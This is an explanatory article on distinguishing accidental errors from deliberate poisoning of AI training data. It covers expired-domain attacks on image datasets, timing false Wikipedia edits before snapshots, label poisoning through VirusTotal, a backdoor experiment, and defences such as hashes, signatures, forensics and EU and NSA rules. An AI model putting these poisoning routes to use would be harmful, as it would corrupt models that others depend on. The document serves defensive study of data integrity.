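| The change came just before the wiki published a copy of its pages | 40% | 2% | 1 to 5 |
| Four other new accounts changed doses of the same drug that day | 30% | 1% | 6 to 1 |
| All five changes raised the dose | 90% | 6% | 90 to 1 |

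Odds of 90 to 1 mean a probability of about 99%. But multiplying this way is valid only if innocent errors produce the four findings independently, and a single innocent cause could produce all of them. A nursing teacher might ask students to improve the wiki by the end of the month and give them a handout with a misprinted dose. The students would open new accounts and enter the same wrong dose on the same pages on the same day, shortly before the monthly copy. If classes like this put errors on drug pages as often as attackers do, the four findings leave the odds about even. The developer would learn more from finding the handout than from a fifth suspicious detail that is consistent with both explanations.

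Knowing who had access to the data can rule people out, but it is little help in determining motive. If only three employees could edit a page, an outsider would have needed a stolen password or help to change it, but one of the three could also have mistyped a dose on it. A lack of suspicious signs is only weak evidence of an innocent error, because a patient attacker can use an old account and spread the changes over months.

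Unrelated mistakes are unlikely to produce a pattern that benefits someone. If every inflated dose is for one company's tablets, the company might have wanted to sell more of them. But a script that drops decimal points could produce the same pattern if only that company's leaflets print doses as "50.0 mg". Even evidence that the company lied to its customers wouldn't show that it was trying to change a model. The developer would need a sign that the model was the target, such as a page shown only to AI crawlers or a public statement of purpose like the one from Poison Fountain's organisers.

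Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Wikipedia's content to companies, includes some of this evidence: the age of an editor's account, the number of edits it has made, its special rights and a model's estimate of how likely other editors are to undo the change. In the service's own example, an editor with 1,632 edits tried to simplify a table entry about the 2024 Summer Olympics, and the model gave the edit a 72% chance of being undone. The edit looks like ordinary housekeeping, and the model estimates whether an edit will last, not whether it was malicious. Wikimedia Enterprise doesn't count wrong information as vandalism if someone added it naively. It also warns that a single edit, even by the most trusted editor, is a weak sign of reliability, because trust comes from several people revising the text.

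### A search for a real attack

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions. Publishing the images would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems, so each developer downloads them later, when a website may have a new owner. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that $60 would have bought enough expired domain names to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets.

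They also checked whether anyone had done this, by looking for websites whose owner and images had both changed since the dataset came out. They still had the original images from one collection of 3.3 million captioned images to compare against. Among the sites that hosted more than ten images, only one fitted the pattern, and its new owner had bought the name to resell it and answered every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of the files turned up two more candidates, but their registrations had only lapsed temporarily, and the original owners still ran them.

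In a larger dataset, LAION-400M, about 180 million images had changed. The researchers examined a few thousand of the affected sites, including the 700 with the most changes, and none appeared malicious. They could not check every site, so they could have missed a small attack.

The site with the advertisements shows how misleading circumstantial evidence can be. After the dataset's release, a stranger took control of the site and replaced its images, as an attacker would, but apparently only wanted to sell the domain name and earn money from visitors. The advertisements count as innocent errors because nobody was trying to corrupt a model. A model trained on them would still learn to associate the old captions with advertisements.

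### What each kind of record guarantees

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character gives a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to build another file with the same code. If a publisher computes the hash of a leaflet that says 50 mg, and someone later changes the dose to 500 mg, the new file's hash won't match the publisher's. But if the leaflet already said 500 mg when the publisher computed the hash, the unchanged file will pass every later check.

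A digital signature also links a file to a person. The signer uses a private key to produce a code for the file, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre helped write, recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision. It also recommends checking the database's certificate before each training run and stopping for a full audit if the check fails.

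| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | The file is the same as when someone computed the hash | Whether the content was true or harmless at that time |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key approved this version | Whether the holder was right and honest, and still controlled the key |
| Dated, signed snapshot | What the dataset contained on that date | Whether it had caught a page in a bad state |
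| Ledger that allows only additions | Which changes people recorded, and in what order | Unrecorded changes, and the reasons for the recorded ones |

These records can still help the developer judge intent. If the ledger shows that a conversion script changed 50 to 500, the developer can look for the same error in everything else the script handled. If it shows that a contractor changed only that figure by hand, the developer can ask the contractor about it. Media files can also carry signed details of their origin and editing, called content credentials. According to the guidance, these details alone can't establish whether the content is true.

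### What dataset maintainers have changed

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of ten datasets about the problem with lapsed websites. The maintainers of six then added hashes of their images, and the researchers gave the most popular download tool an option to check those hashes. Hashes help only if the download program checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but nearly all the programs people used to download the images ignored them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

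Checking hashes also discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in the older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. Requiring an exact match would therefore discard 62% of the surviving images, most of them presumably because a website had resized or re-encoded them. Accepting images that look similar to the originals would keep more, but an attacker could design a harmful image to pass that check.

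LAION, the non-profit organisation behind several of these datasets, computed its hashes in 2023 to stop anyone from swapping images. That December, researchers at Stanford reported that its largest dataset, LAION-5B, contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew it. LAION later compared the same hashes with lists of known illegal images from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them (LAION, 2024). Many of the links were probably dead by then.

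Those images had been in the dataset from the start, so a check for changed files would have passed them. The same hashes helped find bad content only when compared with a list that experts had compiled. There is no comparable list of planted drug doses, and such a list wouldn't include a new false page anyway.

Wikipedia has a different weakness, because developers usually train on copies that it publishes on a schedule. If someone adds a false statement shortly before a copy is made, the copy keeps it even if volunteers delete it from the live page within minutes. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got false edits into 6.5% of English articles if Wikipedia did nothing else to stop them. They thought that many edits would be unlikely in practice, because Wikipedia blocks suspicious accounts and limits how fast people can edit.

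The researchers recommended copying articles in random order, or waiting before releasing a copy and including the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting would help a lot, since editors undid about half of the bad edits in the researchers' data within five minutes and 90% within a day. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but it isn't clear whether it has adopted either remedy. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* describes a move to a new export system and gives guaranteed levels of service as the reason. In another Phabricator discussion, a developer says there are no plans to remove the widely used file of current articles from the old system.

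General web crawls have no trusted original to compare with, and pages change all the time for good reasons. The NSA's guidance suggests trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. This makes an attack harder only if the websites are independent. About 150 sites in the Pravda network can publish the same claim, and two dozen papers repeated "vegetative electron microscopy" without any coordination. The guidance also advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now. Language model developers would find that hard to follow because they take so much of their text from the web.

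### Tracing a failure back to its examples

Sometimes a developer first notices a problem in the model's behaviour, such as a chatbot recommending 500 mg, and can then trace it back to the training data. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for doing this. It groups training examples that affect the model in similar ways, then approximately removes one group's influence and checks whether the failure persists. If it does, the method rules that group out. It repeats this with smaller groups until only the examples behind the failure remain.

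Testing groups of examples can reveal effects that testing one example at a time misses. If fifty pages repeat the wrong dose, removing one still leaves 49 from which the model can learn it, so each page looks unimportant on its own.

A developer who starts from a failure has a much narrower search than one who screens a whole corpus for anything suspicious, which can turn up far more false alarms than planted documents. But someone has to notice the failure first, and a backdoor may stay hidden until the attacker uses it. The developer must also have kept the training data.

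Tracing a model's behavior to its training data can identify the cause but not the motive. Xiao and Aranguri traced OLMo 2's habit of answering some harmful requests to particular pairs of training answers that nobody seems to have planted. A developer can find evidence about intent by checking where the traced data came from. For example, fifty pages suggest a plan if they come from websites that one person registered in the same week, but they suggest a copied error if they all cite the same misprinted handbook.

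### Careless and colluding annotators

Records of annotators' answers and response times can also help distinguish carelessness from collusion. A careless annotator may answer too fast to have read the question, always choose the first option, or give different answers when a question is repeated. Colluding annotators may agree on wrong answers about one subject but label nearly everything else accurately, which protects their reputations. Questions with known answers catch careless annotators but can miss colluders, who can answer them correctly.

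A developer can check whether two annotators are connected by counting the mistakes they share and comparing them with other annotators who answered the same questions. Suppose two annotators each answer 400 questions and get 40 wrong. If the questions are equally hard and the mistakes are independent, the two should share about four. But if 50 of the questions are so hard that each annotator has a 70% chance of getting each one wrong, about 25 shared mistakes would be normal for two people who have never met. If everyone gets those 50 wrong, the questions are probably hard or badly written. If only these two do, something connects them, although it could be a misunderstood instruction.

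Chatbot developers often collect human feedback by showing annotators two answers from a model and asking them to choose the better one. Collusion is harder to spot in this data because any two annotators who get a question wrong have given the same wrong answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence of collusion than it would be with ten options. Many comparisons also have no correct answer, since some annotators may honestly prefer short replies. Dawid and Skene's method doesn't suit these comparisons.

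Suppose several annotators always prefer the answer that recommends one company's painkiller. A developer could test why by swapping the brand names in some of the pairs and changing nothing else. Annotators who judge the medical advice should stick with the same text, while those who favour the company will switch to the other one. Careless annotators will do neither consistently. Even annotators who consistently follow the brand might just be loyal to a familiar name, so proof of collusion would have to come from elsewhere, such as payments or messages between the annotators.

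### When an attacker deceives an honest source

Records of origin are least useful when an honest source unknowingly gives a wrong label. Developers of malware detectors often take their labels from VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from more than 70 antivirus programs. An attacker can submit a file designed to make these programs misclassify it, and VirusTotal then passes the wrong label on to the developers.

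In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) altered harmless Android apps so that, on average, 20 antivirus programs flagged them as malicious. Researchers commonly treat that level of agreement as a sign of real malware. When the altered apps made up 1% of the training data, detectors performed 15% worse at settings meant to give few false alarms. A share of 0.015%, or six files in a collection of 40,000 apps, was enough to make a detector reject particular harmless apps that the researchers had chosen, without much effect on its overall performance.

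In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that caused harmless files to be labelled malicious and malware to be labelled harmless. They took labels from 13 antivirus programs and trained eight detectors. With 0.06% of the training data poisoned for each target, the detectors misclassified an average of 92% of the targets, which were the original, unaltered files. The detectors did almost as well as before on ordinary files. Even with the best of six defences, the attack succeeded 82% of the time.

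Both teams put the altered files into the training data themselves, so the results don't show how often a real developer would collect them. When Yang and colleagues submitted files to VirusTotal, some harmless ones received enough warnings to look like malware. Malware received substantially fewer warnings after it was altered, which the researchers describe only as a potential risk.

Agreement among antivirus programs gave little protection here, because one altered file could mislead many of them. In the Android case, Lan and colleagues point out that the programs had a real reason for each warning, even though the app did nothing harmful. A provenance ledger would correctly record that the file and its label came from VirusTotal, and every signature on it could be valid.

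Any malicious intent lies with whoever submitted the file, so a developer needs to know where both the example and its label came from. For example, a careful pharmacist who reviews a forged case report may approve the 500 mg dose it lists, and her signature would show only that an honest expert had read the report. Knowing who supplied the report and what else they had sent would be more useful.

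### Does the law depend on intent?

The European Union's AI Act covers errors and attacks in separate provisions for high-risk systems. Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, an article in a Spanish regional newspaper, adds that developers must have procedures for verifying where their data came from and how it was collected. These requirements apply regardless of why an error occurred, since a wrong dose makes the data less accurate whether it was mistyped, inflated by a quack or planted by an attacker.

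Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to manipulate their training data. An attempt implies intent, so the quack's page would fall outside this provision if he only wanted his customers' money. But the developer has to prepare before any attack happens, and that duty applies without proof of any particular person's intent.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

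The NSA's guidance is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), a notice from the American cybersecurity agency dated 22 May, encourages federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. Most of the guidance's advice applies whatever the cause of an error. It covers accidental duplicates, missing descriptions and biased samples as well as poisoning, and hashes and access controls protect against employees' mistakes as well as deliberate tampering.

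In the guidance, intent matters mainly when a system's performance changes and the operator has to decide whether someone is attacking it. Some of the advice suits random errors better than deliberate ones. For example, the guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. This helps when the clean data contradict a false claim, but it did not stop the backdoor in the 250-document experiment.

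NIST's 2025 taxonomy depends most directly on intent because it classifies attacks, partly by what the attacker wants to achieve. It doesn't cover a dose of 500 mg entered by accident. The taxonomy helps a security team plan for different attackers, but a team that has just found a wrong dose would first have to decide whether it was an attack.

| Document | What it asks for or describes | Does it depend on intent? |
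|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Data as free of errors as possible, from known origins | No |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Resistance to manipulation of training data | Yes, in defining the threat, but nobody has to prove an attack |
| NSA guidance, May 2025 | Records, checks and monitoring | Mostly no |
| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | Types of attack | Yes |

These documents set no standard for how sure a developer must be before calling a bad example an attack. Once Article 10 applies, developers of high-risk systems will have to deal with known errors even if they can't tell whether an attacker caused them.
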